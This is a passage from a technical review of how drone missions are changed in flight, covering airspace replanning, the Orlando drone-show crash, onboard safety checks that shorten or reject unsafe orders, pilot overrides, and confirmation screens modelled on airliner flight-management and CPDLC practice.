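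The third row is another instance of the two generals problem. If the screen showed only the new route after the operator pressed "confirm", it would present a guess as a fact. The operator may also press the button again, so a repeated confirmation has to be harmless. If each confirmation includes the draft plan's identifier, an aircraft that has already adopted that plan can acknowledge the repeat without adopting the plan again. The confirmation should also have an expiry time, or a message stuck in a queue could start a new mission several minutes late.

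In the fourth row, going back to the old plan may be more dangerous than continuing, because the patrol drone might already have dropped below its patrol height and changed its camera settings. In Zudaire and colleagues' method, the onboard controller contains the whole changeover, so the drone can finish it without help from the ground. If a later step needed new permission, the drone would have to wait somewhere that satisfied the transition requirements.

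### When the airspace reservation has to change too

Some updates must also reach an uncrewed traffic management (UTM) service, which drone operators use to share their planned flights and avoid conflicts. Lamprecht (2025), in *Click To Fly Mission Replanning (Force Parameter)*, describes a design for handling these updates at DroneUp, a US drone delivery company. The document records a design decision and gives no flight results.

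"Click-to-fly" lets a pilot send a drone on a detour by clicking on a map. Before the drone can resume its mission, it needs a new plan that reaches at least its next unfinished objective, and UTM needs an updated "flight intent", the description of the planned flight. If the detour makes the drone miss its reserved time in the airspace, the planning service has to replan the entire mission.

In an early version of the design, replanning began only when the pilot pressed "resume", which could mean a long wait. Lamprecht's alternative starts sooner:

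1. The pilot clicks a destination, and the drone sets off.
2. On the way, the drone requests a new plan that starts from that destination.
3. The planning service on the ground prepares the plan while the pilot's "resume" button is disabled.
4. The system sends the plan to the drone and the new flight intent to UTM.
5. The pilot's screen shows that replanning is complete, and the button becomes available.
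6. The pilot presses it, and the drone starts the new plan.

If the pilot orders another detour before resuming, the system discards the plan. The plan is on board before the order to start, which is similar to the arrangement in the link-failure table.

The diagram for this sequence shows the flight intent going to UTM, but no reply before the pilot's screen shows that replanning is complete. If UTM then rejected the flight, the drone would hold a complete plan for airspace it could not use. Waiting for the pilot to press "resume" limits this danger only if the button stays inactive until UTM accepts the flight. The software may work that way, but Lamprecht does not say so.

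For the detour itself, the design distinguishes between no answer from UTM and a refusal. If UTM is unavailable, the pilot can repeat the order with "force=1", which tells the drone to ignore the communication error. If UTM has found a conflict, the pilot can use "force=2" to fly anyway and take responsibility. The "force=2" option is mainly for emergencies, when DroneUp's requirements do not allow an airspace conflict to block the order. But the company can configure the pilot's screen to send "force=2" on the first attempt, so an order with "force=2" does not prove that the pilot saw a warning.

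Lamprecht also has the drone send its full current plan every time it reconnects. This takes more data than sending an identifier, but the ground needs the full plan if it changed while the link was down. The drone has to send other information in some cases too. If it stops because its sensors detect a crane, for example, it has to report the crane's position when it requests a new plan. Otherwise the planning service has no record of the crane and could send the drone straight back towards it.

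Requests for new plans pass through a messaging service that very rarely delays them for a long time. Among other remedies, Lamprecht proposes an alert that the drone seems idle.

### The Orlando drone show

With a large fleet, an update can also reach most of the aircraft but not all. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements was flying a light show of about 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, when several collided shortly after take-off. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The errors that led to the crash occurred during preparations on the ground rather than in a mid-mission update, but the crew also had to get the right data to every aircraft.

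According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones at first would not accept their launch data. The crew restarted the whole fleet, removed two drones that still had faults and launched the rest, which all showed green. It later emerged that nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths.

The final report put more weight on a different error. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres off its correct position, which made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the audience. When someone adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. WFTV does not say whether the other two were the ones the crew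 removed, so their part in the collisions is unclear.

The pilot's laptop also had an outdated geofence buffer of 5 metres. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer to 1 metre. The company now requires independent verification of show settings and locks them, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The green indicators evidently did not guarantee that each drone had the right data. If the crew had been able to compare plan identifiers across the fleet, they could have found the two drones with a different centre before take-off. The comparison would not have revealed that the other 498 drones' centre was in the wrong place, because they all had the same one.

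## When should the aircraft refuse or alter an order?

Comparing plan identifiers can confirm that an order reached the drone intact, but an intact order can still send the drone into a hillside. One approach is to treat every order as a request. Onboard software uses the aircraft's newer data to work out whether the aircraft can carry out the request safely, then accepts, shortens or rejects it.

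Nelson and colleagues describe this design for small drones that hover near people. It covers short movements, such as "go right", that the operator can request by voice, gesture or on-screen button. They argue that earlier research on such controls focused on recognising what the operator meant and assumed the drone could then do it safely.

### How "go right" becomes a movement

Before requesting any movements, the operator has to pair with one drone. The operator sends a pairing request containing their position, and the drone turns to face them and confirms the pairing, possibly with a light or a sound. From then on, "right" means the operator's right, so a drone facing the operator moves to its own left when told to go right.

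This saves the operator from working out which way a distant drone is pointing, which the Thames Valley pilot could not do. But the drone must keep facing the operator, which makes turns awkward. When ordered to turn, it rotates slowly through a full circle until it faces the operator again. The prototype recognises gestures for turning but does not act on them yet, partly because "go left" must still mean the operator's left when the drone is halfway round.

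Each request goes through six stages:

1. *Interpret*: the software matches the input to one of a fixed set of movements and calculates how confident it is in the match. A doubtful match goes no further.
2. *Validate*: it predicts the drone's path and checks whether the path is safe.
3. *Constrain*: if the path is unsafe, it shortens the movement or rejects the request.
4. *Execute*: the drone makes the approved movement.
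5. *Monitor*: the software keeps checking for danger during the movement.
6. *Complete or abort*: the drone finishes the movement, or stops and hovers. After an abort, it returns to its anchor when it can do so safely.

The validation stage uses four groups of checks:

| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Terrain | The drone stays above a minimum height and keeps a minimum clearance along the whole predicted path |
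| Separation | The path stays far enough from the predicted or reserved path of every nearby drone |
| Flight envelope | The distance, speed and rate of turn are within set limits |
| Confidence and age of data | The software is sure enough of the order, the drone's position and the terrain, and its data on nearby drones is recent |

Shortening a movement can solve a problem with terrain or separation, but it cannot make old data any newer.

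In Nelson and colleagues' examples, one request moves the drone at most 1 metre sideways, forwards or backwards, or half a metre up or down. The drone must also stay within 5 metres of its anchor. The anchor moves with each new command, so this second limit does not cap the total distance, and ten requests to go right could take the drone 10 metres. A single request cannot move the drone 5 metres from its new anchor, so the second limit matters mainly if something else, such as a gust, moves the drone.

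### Shortening or rejecting a request

Suppose the drone is hovering 3.3 metres above a slope, and the minimum height is 3 metres. To the operator's right, the ground rises by half a metre for every metre. If the drone moves right by d metres without climbing, its height above the ground will be

*3.3 − 0.5d.*

A full 1-metre step would leave 2.8 metres, which is below the 3-metre minimum, so the software shortens the movement along the same path and checks it again. If it removes 20 centimetres at a time, a step of 80 centimetres also fails, because it leaves 2.9 metres. A step of 60 centimetres leaves exactly 3 metres, so the drone moves that far. If the operator repeats the request, the software rejects it, because any further movement to the right would take the drone below the minimum.

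The drone could have moved the full metre if it had also climbed 20 centimetres, but the operator might have been trying to avoid a branch overhead. Nelson and colleagues allow the software to delay a request or substitute a safer movement, though their written requirements specify only shortening or rejecting requests.

A shortened movement can also defeat the purpose of the order. If the operator wanted to drop a medical package a metre further from a patient, moving only 60 centimetres may not be enough. The drone should report that it stopped early, or the operator may release the package in the wrong place.

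The calculation is also probably more precise than its data. FOCA allows 3 metres for satellite positioning error. On this slope, a 3-metre sideways error changes the height of the ground below the drone by 1.5 metres, five times the drone's 30-centimetre margin. The minimum height would have to allow for that error, or the drone would have to measure its height directly with a rangefinder.

Nelson and colleagues tested the design only with a laboratory prototype and a simple simulated drone, shown as a flat image in a three-dimensional plot. When they added obstacles to the simulation, the software stopped or limited the drone's movement. The simulation does not account for wind, drift in satellite positioning or delay on the command link. They tested gesture recognition at close range in ideal conditions, using OpenAI's GPT 5.0. They give no success rates and call the work a foundation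 for later systems.

The prototype also discards any spoken phrase that it cannot match to its list of permitted phrases. This is reasonable for "go right", because the drone keeps hovering, but if the software discards a muffled "stop", the drone keeps moving. The confidence threshold can differ between speech and gestures, but Nelson and colleagues do not propose a lower one for "stop". They probably should, since stopping by mistake is usually much less dangerous than failing to stop.

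### Why the aircraft has to check again

A request that is safe when the software approves it can become dangerous within seconds. Suppose another drone is 40 metres away and approaching at 10 metres a second, and the two must stay at least 10 metres apart. A one-second sideways step passes the check because the other drone will be about 30 metres away when the step ends. But if the request then waits three seconds in a queue, the other drone is only 10 metres away when the step begins and arrives a second later.

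The ground control station can still make an early check while the operator is editing an order. This gives the operator a quick answer and avoids sending orders that obviously won't work. But the station's data is older than the aircraft's, so the aircraft should make the final check just before it acts. It also has to keep checking as it moves, in case the situation changes.

NASA has flown software that makes such a final check. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe an eight-rotor drone with a research computer that watches for hazards and can order the autopilot to change mode. A separate monitor first checks whether the new mode is possible in the drone's current state:

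| New mode | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Land immediately | None |
| Hover | Working navigation and speed data |
| Fly to an assigned landing point | The same, plus valid landing coordinates |
| Resume the mission plan | Working navigation and speed data, valid waypoints and the pilot's permission, given by the throttle setting |

The monitor checks orders from the research computer, but the same rules would suit orders from a person. Those rules would have rejected the Thames Valley pilot's attempt to send his drone home, and a clear reason on the screen might have prompted him to try flying it back manually.

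Ancel and colleagues made 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done, then 54 in which it could act. The monitor never rejected an order in flight, because the research computer issued only valid ones. The team tested the rejection logic in the laboratory. The flights suggest that the monitor does not interfere with valid orders, but they do not show what happens when it rejects an order in flight.

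### Exceptions to built-in behaviour

An aircraft's built-in safety rules can also conflict with its mission. *Cautious Adaptation of Defiant Components* (Maia, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical drone carrying a kidney over the Thames between two London hospitals. The manufacturer has programmed it to land when its battery falls to 10%. The battery reaches that level over the river, 2 kilometres from the drone's destination. A favourable wind would let the drone finish the trip, but its program will make it land in the water.

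The hospital's contractor may not have the drone's source code and cannot redesign it. Maia and colleagues therefore put a "wrapper" around the software, a small program that intercepts the call to the landing function. Over water, the wrapper has two exceptions:

- If the hospital is within 2 kilometres and the wind is strong, the drone keeps flying.
- Otherwise, it moves sideways until it is over land, and then lands.

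Otherwise, the drone lands as the manufacturer intended. Before using a wrapper, engineers check a model of the system to confirm that the original drone fails the mission in the exceptional situation and that the wrapped one succeeds. They also confirm that the wrapped drone still meets its original specification in all other situations, which makes the adaptation "cautious".

Nelson's software examines every request and blocks those it cannot approve. Maia's wrapper acts only when one of its listed exceptions arises, so it interferes less but does not help in unlisted situations.

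Maia and colleagues simulated 100 flights with each version of the drone at three wind settings:

| Chance of a strong gust each second | Delivered, original | Delivered, with wrapper | Landed in water, original | Landed in water, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 67 | 31 | 0 |
| 100% | 52 | 75 | 43 | 0 |

Much of the benefit came simply from a better response to a low battery over a river, which was to move over land before landing. The riskier exception, which keeps the drone flying, added 23 deliveries when strong wind was constant and none when it was rare. All 23 drones reached the hospital, but a real battery at 10% may be less predictable than a simulated one.

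The exceptions are also easy to get wrong. The condition for flying on depends on the wind's strength but apparently not its direction, so a strong headwind could keep a nearly empty drone over the river. In the published code, both exceptions apply in a strong wind at exactly 2 kilometres, the distance in the team's opening example, although one makes the drone move aside and the other makes it continue.

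Exceptions can also conflict with one another. In a later experiment, a drone waiting for its radio connection to recover could run down to 10% battery, which triggered the landing function. Maia and colleagues gave the low-battery exception priority. They never installed the wrappers on real drones, and their simulator ignored the time needed to change the drone's behaviour.

### Who should have the last word?

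The main argument for letting the aircraft refuse is that people make slips and a refusal usually does little harm. If a drone rejects an order to fly towards a slope, it normally hovers, and the operator can try something else. Onboard software can also react without waiting for the command link.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best flight evidence that such protection can work against a determined pilot. It reports tests in September 2024 on a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between them. The software passed all 14 tests, although the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. In earlier tests, the same approach stopped a quadcopter from over 100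 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

The argument for letting the operator overrule the aircraft is that its software may be working with bad data. PX4's *Collision Prevention* describes a feature that slows or stops a multirotor before it hits an obstacle. If the autopilot receives no distance readings for half a second, it displays "No range data received, no movement allowed" and stops the drone from moving horizontally. After five seconds without data, it switches to hold. A broken sensor can therefore stop a drone that has nothing near it, which is dangerous if the drone has to leave the airspace, as in the earlier motorway example.

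To move again, the pilot has to turn off the protection or select another mode. Another setting lets the drone fly in directions its sensors do not cover, which avoids blocking safe movements. But according to PX4, if one of several sensors fails while this setting is on, the drone can fly unprotected in the direction that sensor was covering, which could allow a collision.

A sensor or a stored map cannot establish whether somebody has permission to be in a place. In 2015, drones made by the Chinese company DJI refused by default to enter or take off in certain restricted areas, though users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of those areas (Fortune, 2015). On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

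DJI's *Get The Facts* (2025) describes this as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". The company argues that operators bear final responsibility and that authorities can now enforce the rules using Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location. Another DJI statement with the same title says the system was always an educational tool and never an enforcement one, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 version, which stopped drones from flying. DJI's argument also concerns legal permission, so it is a poor reason for a drone to obey an order that would fly it into a wall.

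In ArduPilot, the pilot's ability to override object avoidance depends on the flight mode. ArduPilot's *Copter Object Avoidance* describes one mode in which the software steers away from objects but the pilot can always override it. In Loiter mode, the pilot cannot force the drone into an object. An operator who changes mode may therefore gain or lose this override, perhaps without meaning to.

### Designs between refusal and obedience

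Instead of switching suddenly from the pilot's command to its own, the software on the F-16 blends the two:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.*

The backup command starts a manoeuvre prepared in advance. On the F-16 this was a level turn through 180 degrees, while the quadcopter's was to stop inside the fence. The software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre now, and calculates the smallest safety margin it would have on the way. It then sets

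*λ = e^(−β × margin),*

where β determines how early the software steps in. As an illustration, take a margin in seconds and a β of 0.5. With 10 seconds to spare, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command, and with 2 seconds, about 37%. At the limit it supplies all of it, so the aircraft still has the last word there. Blending suits steering, but a drone cannot half-release a parcel.

PX4's collision feature can also change the direction a pilot commands. If a slightly different direction is clearer of obstacles, the drone may take it, and PX4 suggests allowing up to 30 degrees either side. A larger angle can make the drone seem to slide in directions the pilot didn't command.

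Another option is to correct the information used to make a decision and leave the decision itself alone. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, each flown by a program that could speed the drone up, slow it down or hold its speed. The program had learned to keep drones 100 metres apart using accurate satellite positions. In the tests, the positions could be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis, so two drones that appeared to be 220 metres apart on an east–west line might be only 100 metres apart.

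When Zongo and Wei used this worst case in a safety filter that overrode the program's choices, safety barely improved. When they instead gave the program the worst-case positions and let it choose, the number of times drones came within 100 metres of each other fell by 90%. This suggests that a display for human operators might show how close an obstacle could be, as well as its most likely position. But the program had been trained through millions of repetitions, and a person might respond to a worst-case display very differently.

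A refusal should also come with a reason. PX4's message about missing range data is useful because it tells the pilot that the problem is a sensor and may not be an obstacle. A bare "rejected" leaves the operator to guess, and may encourage them to switch off every protection that could be responsible. The reason also affects what sort of override makes sense:

| Reason for the refusal | Possible response |
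|---|---|
| The aircraft cannot do it, for example because it has no home position | Reject the order and offer something it can do. An override would not help |
| A working sensor detects an obstacle | Shorten the movement or stop |
| Sensor data is missing or contradictory | Stop, name the sensor, and let the operator approve slow movement in one direction |
| A map shows a restricted area | Refuse by default, with a temporary unlock for an operator who has permission |

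These pairings are a judgement based on the systems above, and nobody has tested them as a set. The aircraft would decide most physical questions and the operator would decide questions of permission, while sensor faults would fall between the two.

An override should disable only the check that is wrong, and only for as long as necessary. Suppose the terrain map in the "go right" example still shows a bank of earth that builders have since removed. The operator could tell the drone to ignore the map for one 1-metre movement within the next ten seconds. The drone would still check for other drones and use its rangefinder to measure its height. Watchkeeper's master override, by contrast, disabled every automatic abort. DroneUp's "force=1" is closer to the limited override described here, because it bypasses only a communication error.

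Restoring the protection can be risky as well. On NASA's drone, the pilot could use a switch to disconnect the research computer from the autopilot. During one flight, the pilot did this to fly past a simulated hazard, then reconnected the computer. By then the drone was between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd. The computer immediately sent a landing order that had been waiting, and the drone began to descend. The pilot took back control within seconds, as Ancel and colleagues had planned for, but over a real street that landing could have put the drone among the people it was supposed to protect. Before an override ends, the display should show what the aircraft will do next. If a temporary unlock runs out while a drone is still inside a restricted area, the drone should refuse to go further in, but it must still be able to leave.

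## What should a confirmation step show and ask?

Onboard checks can block an order that would fly a drone into a hillside, but they cannot catch a mistaken order that is safe to fly, such as searching the wrong valley for a missing person. Only the operator knows which valley they meant. A confirmation step displays the change and requires the operator to approve it separately before it takes effect, which gives them a chance to find the mistake.

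A confirmation step should show the operator something they did not know when they gave the order, such as where the drone will go and what it will stop doing. An "Are you sure?" prompt gives little help, because the operator was already sure when they drew the route.

### The airliner's Execute key

Airliners have a well-established version of this step. A flight management computer stores the route and steers the aircraft along it through the autopilot. *Method and apparatus for an improved flight management system* (Griffin, Hayes and Gunn, 2001), a Boeing patent, describes how the crew change that route. A pilot types waypoints into a unit with a keyboard and a small screen, and a separate display draws them on a map. A key marked "Execute" lights up to show that there is a change to the active route. When the pilot presses it, the change takes effect and the light goes out.

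According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021), the word "MOD" appears in front of the page title once a pilot alters the route, which means that the changes are not yet in force. An "ERASE" prompt also appears with the first change, and pressing it removes all the changes and restores the active data. In Aerowinx's *NG FMC*, a flight simulator manual, the map shows a pending course as a dashed white line. The crew can edit the draft plan, compare it with the active plan or discard it. The aircraft keeps flying the active plan until someone presses Execute, so a typing error in the draft does not by itself turn the aircraft.

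Inserting a waypoint can leave a gap in the route, which the 737's computer marks with a row of empty boxes. While the gap is there, the distance to the destination on another page is wrong. A drone's draft plan could have the same problem. If the software added up the battery needed for each leg and one leg was missing, the total would be too low. The screen should then show "cannot calculate" instead of a figure.

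Griffin and his co-inventors wanted to improve a system in which keyboard units could take over if the flight management computers failed. A change on one unit did not reach the others, so the crew had to retype it on each and could make a new mistake each time. The patent links the units so that executing a change on one updates them all. Several ground control stations can follow one drone, so they need something similar. If one person has a draft open, everyone else who can edit the plan should see that it exists and whose it is.

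### The parts of the step

For a drone, a full confirmation step has six parts, each aimed at a different error:

| Part | Error it should catch |
|---|---|
| A draft plan kept apart from the active plan | The operator thinks a change has taken effect when it hasn't, or the drone starts flying a half-finished edit |
| A map showing both routes | The operator has moved the wrong waypoint or chosen the wrong area |
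| Stated consequences | The route looks fine but uses too much battery, drops a task or enters closed airspace |
| A separate act of approval | Someone touches a key or a screen by accident |
| A readback from the aircraft | The plan on board differs from the one the operator approved |
| An expiry time | The order arrives after the situation has changed |

The confirmation step should show the written consequences beside the map because many of the mistakes described earlier would look harmless on a map alone. The detour that left a drone 20 seconds short of battery would appear as a short line out and back. A flat map also doesn't show the height of a route or that the drone will fly away with a parcel still on board.

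The confirmation step should also show when the changeover will happen. In Zudaire and colleagues' delivery example, a line such as "New mission starts after the stop at C, in about 70 seconds" would keep the operator from mistaking the delay for a failure and resending the order.

### Reading back the plan on board

Airline crews now also receive new routes as data through controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC), which carries text messages between air traffic control and the cockpit. Some of these messages contain a route that the crew can load directly into the flight management computer. According to *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026), a briefing on Canadian airspace by the airline association IATA, the crew load the route, review it and execute it, and only then send "accept".

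The computer checks only whether the message's format suits its navigation database. Nav Canada's *GOLD reroute procedures* (2026) make the crew responsible for verifying that the route is complete, that its waypoints are in the right order, that it has no gaps they cannot resolve, and that it is acceptable for weather and fuel. Several airlines also require crews to execute the route before accepting it. According to Nav Canada, this avoids error-prone switching between two displays and helps ensure that the crew carry out the change.

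A controller may ask the crew to confirm their assigned route. If the crew answers before loading the new route, the aircraft sends back the old one, according to OPSGROUP, an organisation for people in international flight operations.

A drone's ground control station could mislead its operator in much the same way. If the station sends a plan and then displays its own copy marked "sent", the operator has no evidence of which plan is on board. A useful readback comes from the drone's memory after the drone has adopted the plan. Software can compare the plan identifiers, as described earlier, while the operator sees a few facts that the drone has calculated. The estimated battery time left on return is a good choice because the drone has newer data. If the draft showed five minutes and the drone's estimate is two, the operator should stop and find out why.

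### When an approval is too old

FlightGlobal reports that a fault in the Iridium satellite network caused queued clearances to reach airliners hours late, when they no longer applied. Some of the delayed messages reached the wrong flight. The pilots' federation IFALPA warned that crews could not see when a controller had sent a message.

Airliners have latency monitors to catch messages that arrive late. *NAT OPS Bulletin 2018_002* (2018) says the most serious case would be a pilot carrying out a clearance that was no longer valid. ICAO's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* describes how the monitor works in oceanic airspace managed from New Zealand. When an aircraft enters, the crew receives an automatic message asking them to set a maximum delay of 300 seconds. If a later message takes longer than that, Boeing-type systems display it with a warning. Airbus-type systems reject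 it without showing it to the crew, and send the controller a request to resend it or call by voice. If the late message is displayed, Gulfstream's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* instructs pilots to contact the controller by voice and not to act on the message until they have an explanation.

A drone has nobody on board to read a warning, so it should follow the Airbus approach and reject a late order. It should also report the rejection with a message such as "Order expired, patrol continues". Otherwise the operator may assume the drone has started the new mission.

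Five minutes is far too long for an approval to remain valid for most small drones, since a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. A better limit is based on the plan. If a plan has 100 seconds of battery to spare and each second of delay uses one second of that reserve, the approval cannot remain valid for more than 100 seconds. A shorter limit may apply if another aircraft is approaching or permission to enter an area is about to end.

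### How strict should the step be?

Too many confirmation steps can also be dangerous. If the operator must spend two seconds confirming an order to hold before the drone starts braking, the drone in the earlier example needs 67.5 metres to stop instead of 37.5. A mistaken hold usually uses only a few seconds of battery, so the delay is a greater risk than the mistake.

The strictness should therefore depend on how easily the operator can reverse the order and how much harm a delay could do. The following scheme is a design judgement that follows from these two questions:

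| Order | If it is a mistake | If it comes late | Suggested confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The operator resumes the mission | The drone may hit something | None |
| Return home | The operator can cancel, but the drone loses time on its task | The drone may run short of battery | A slide or long press, with the home point and return height on screen |
| Move a waypoint | The operator can move it back before the drone gets there | Usually little | Both routes on the map, then one act of approval |
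| New goal | The drone may drop tasks or change its software | Usually little | A full preview |
| Drop a parcel or stop the engine in the air | Nobody can undo it | Depends on the case | A preview and two different physical actions |

A slide or long press takes about a second and is hard to do by accident, but it protects only against stray touches. The Thames Valley pilot meant to press "return to home", so a slide would not have helped him. He needed to see "No home point recorded" when he pressed it.

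Some new goals are urgent, such as when the authorities close the airspace around a drone. The operator can then split the change into two steps. The first is a short order, easy to approve, that sends the drone to a prepared waiting place outside the closed airspace. The full preview follows once the drone arrives.

L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2024) requires airline crews to reply to every message, but gives them more time when a message loads a route, so that they can cross-check it. A drone's confirmation screen could also allow more time for route changes, if the drone has enough battery to wait.

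### A headset cord and a self-destruct timer

The separate act of approval must be hard to perform by accident. In 2011, sailors aboard the frigate USS *Halyburton* found a fault in the control station of the Fire Scout, a US Navy drone helicopter. *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report*, a blog post by CDR Salamander (2011), quotes the Pentagon test report. The space bar worked like an "Enter" key for whichever window was selected. An operator's headset cord hit the space bar and started the countdown timer for the aircraft's self-destruct function.

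UAS Vision carries a newspaper story with the same quotation and dates the report to 24 June. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, confirms in its later annual review that it submitted an early fielding report that month, but the review does not mention the space bar. According to Fox News, the self-destruct procedure takes several steps to complete, and the crew did not lose the helicopter. The Navy disputed other parts of the test report. For example, its managers objected to counting a five-minute loss of the data link as a failed mission (Breaking Defense, 2011). A Navy spokeswoman told the newspaper that the programme had made changes in response to the report.

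An "Are you sure?" window might not have prevented this. If the new window also accepted the space bar, a cord resting on the key could confirm both prompts. An approval button for a serious order should have no keyboard shortcut, and a window that opens while the operator is typing should ignore keys that are already pressed. Requiring a different movement for each stage, such as a slide followed by a key under a cover, makes it much less likely that one accident will complete both stages.

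The same report describes another fault: if an operator deleted a target from a list during flight, the station lost its link with the helicopter, and the crew had to follow an emergency procedure to regain control. A confirmation step would not have helped, because it could only have described what the designers expected the command to do. Developers have to find such faults in testing.

### A slider for nervous zebras

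Some changes in flight look too small to need confirmation. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, describe software that watches a herd through a drone's camera and warns the operator before the animals run away. It calculates

*alertness = animals with their heads up / animals detected,*

and gives a warning when the result stays above a threshold for three video frames in a row. The operator can move that threshold with a slider during the flight, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Herds used to people can tolerate about 0.5, while others need about 0.2.

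A threshold of 0.3 is hard to picture. In a herd of five, it means the warning comes when two animals raise their heads. Moving the slider to 0.35 changes nothing, because two out of five is 0.4, which is still above the threshold. In a herd of nine, the same movement raises the number from three animals to four. A label such as "Warns at 3 of 9 heads up" would show the operator what they are changing, and the software could update it as they move the slider.

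Moving the slider currently needs no approval, because it affects only the warnings and the operator can move it back at once. Kline and colleagues plan to connect the alertness score to the flight controls, so the drone slows as the herd becomes nervous. If a future slider sets when that slowing begins, moving it up could let the drone fly closer at full speed and scare the herd away. The operator should then have to approve an increase, but a decrease could still take effect immediately.

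The system was tested on recordings of seven flights. In the four where animals ran, the software would have warned the operator 51 seconds earlier on average. Kline and colleagues estimate that 82.8% of video frames would be usable, compared with 71.9% under manual piloting. This estimate assumes that the operator responds within five seconds and that the response works, neither of which can be established from recordings.

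### When nobody answers

If an operator draws a new route but turns to something else before confirming it, the drone should continue with its active plan and the draft should expire. When the drone or its ground software proposes the change, it is harder to decide what should happen if the operator doesn't respond.

Lockheed Martin demonstrated such a system with a Stalker XE, a small fixed-wing drone. According to the company's own account (Lockheed Martin, 2025), the team simulated several fuel problems, and software in the ground command system produced and displayed options for a new plan within seconds. After the operator chose one, the software gave the Stalker's remaining tasks to a second drone, an Alta X, and ordered the Stalker back to base. DroneXL, which covered the demonstration in January 2026, praised it for leaving the decision to a person.

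This is management by consent, in which the automation proposes a change and acts only if the person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person objects in time. The two differ most when the operator is silent:

| | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The old plan continues | The new plan starts |
| Link fails before the answer | An approval cannot reach the drone | An objection cannot reach the drone |
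| Work for the operator | Answer every proposal | Read every proposal, but answer only the bad ones |
| Better suited to | Dropping tasks, entering new airspace, landing near people | Going home on a low battery, leaving closed airspace |

Lockheed Martin does not describe what the options looked like or what the Stalker would have done if nobody had chosen one. A drone with a fuel problem should not wait indefinitely for a choice. The choice also affected two aircraft, so a good display would have shown whether the Alta X had enough battery for its new tasks, which of its own tasks it would abandon, and how much fuel the Stalker would have when it got home.

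Management by exception gives the operator less time than it appears to. Suppose a drone sends a message that it will turn for home in ten seconds, and a signal takes half a second each way. The operator has nine seconds to read the message and object. If they spend eight of those dealing with another drone, they have one second left. Silence may mean that the operator agrees or that they never saw the message. The drone can at least require an automatic reply from the ground station confirming that the message has appeared on the screen. Without that reply, it should not treat silence as agreement.

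The two approaches can also work together. In the earlier energy example, the drone was 4 kilometres from home with 320 seconds of battery to spare. It could offer the operator several new plans and wait for consent. If no answer came within, say, 280 seconds, it would announce that it was about to return home, and would do so unless the operator objected in the next 40 seconds. The drone would need the operator's consent for a new task but not for returning home. The countdown should be visible from the start, so that an operator who is busy elsewhere can see how long they have to answer.

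### The patrol drone's screen

The patrol drone's order to search for the missing person is a good test of a confirmation step because it changes nearly everything about the mission at once. The example screen below uses invented numbers and assumes the drone flies at 15 metres a second and has 1,500 seconds of battery left.

> **DRAFT. Drone 4 is still flying the patrol.**
>
> **Goal:** Search the north slope for red objects. The software cannot recognise a person or a jacket.
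>
> **Map:** Solid line, patrol. Dashed line, search.
>
> **Changeover:** 95 seconds. The drone flies 900 m, descends from 100 m to 30 m, turns its camera down and starts red detection.
>
> **Battery on return:** 5 min 25 s. Required reserve: 3 min.
>
> **Stops:** Live video and visits to patrol points 3 to 8.
>
> **Enters:** North slope, 30 m above the ground. Permission ends at 14:45. A power line passes 12 m below the route.
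>
> **If it detects red:** The drone LANDS THERE without asking. *Change to "hover and ask"*
>
> **If you do nothing:** The patrol continues. This draft expires in 60 seconds.
>
> *Discard* | *Edit* | *Press for 1 second to start search*

The battery figure assumes 840 seconds of searching and a 240-second flight home:

*1,500 − 95 − 840 − 240 = 325 seconds.*

The drone has 145 seconds of battery to spare beyond the 180-second reserve. If it flies directly away from the slope while the operator reads, each second of reading uses two seconds of battery, one flying away and one flying back. The draft could therefore stay valid for 72 seconds at most, and the screen allows 60. The operator could get more time by ordering the drone to hold first. If hovering uses about as much power as cruising, each second of reading then uses one second of battery, and the draft could stay valid for up to 145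 seconds.

The screen has about 130 words, which take around 40 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. That is acceptable for a search of 14 minutes, but it leaves little room for more text. Information that hasn't changed, such as the drone's maximum speed, should stay off the screen. DOT&E lists excessive cautions, warnings and advisories among the reasons the Fire Scout programme had to delay its main operational test.

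The most important line is the one about landing. The staff asked for a search and may not have thought about the drone descending by itself towards an injured person or a red tent. By approving the search, they also approve a landing that could happen ten minutes later, when they are watching something else. The screen therefore offers "hover and ask" as an alternative, which requires a separate confirmation before the drone lands.

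Once the operator has approved the plan and the drone has adopted it, the display changes:

> **Drone 4 reports: SEARCH PLAN ACTIVE.** Changeover, step 1 of 4. Battery on return, drone's estimate: 4 min 5 s.

In this case the operator took 40 seconds to decide, while the drone flew directly away from the slope. This used 80 seconds of battery, so the drone's estimate is 80 seconds lower than the figure in the draft. The estimate is still above the reserve, so the search can go ahead.

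### When the order is spoken

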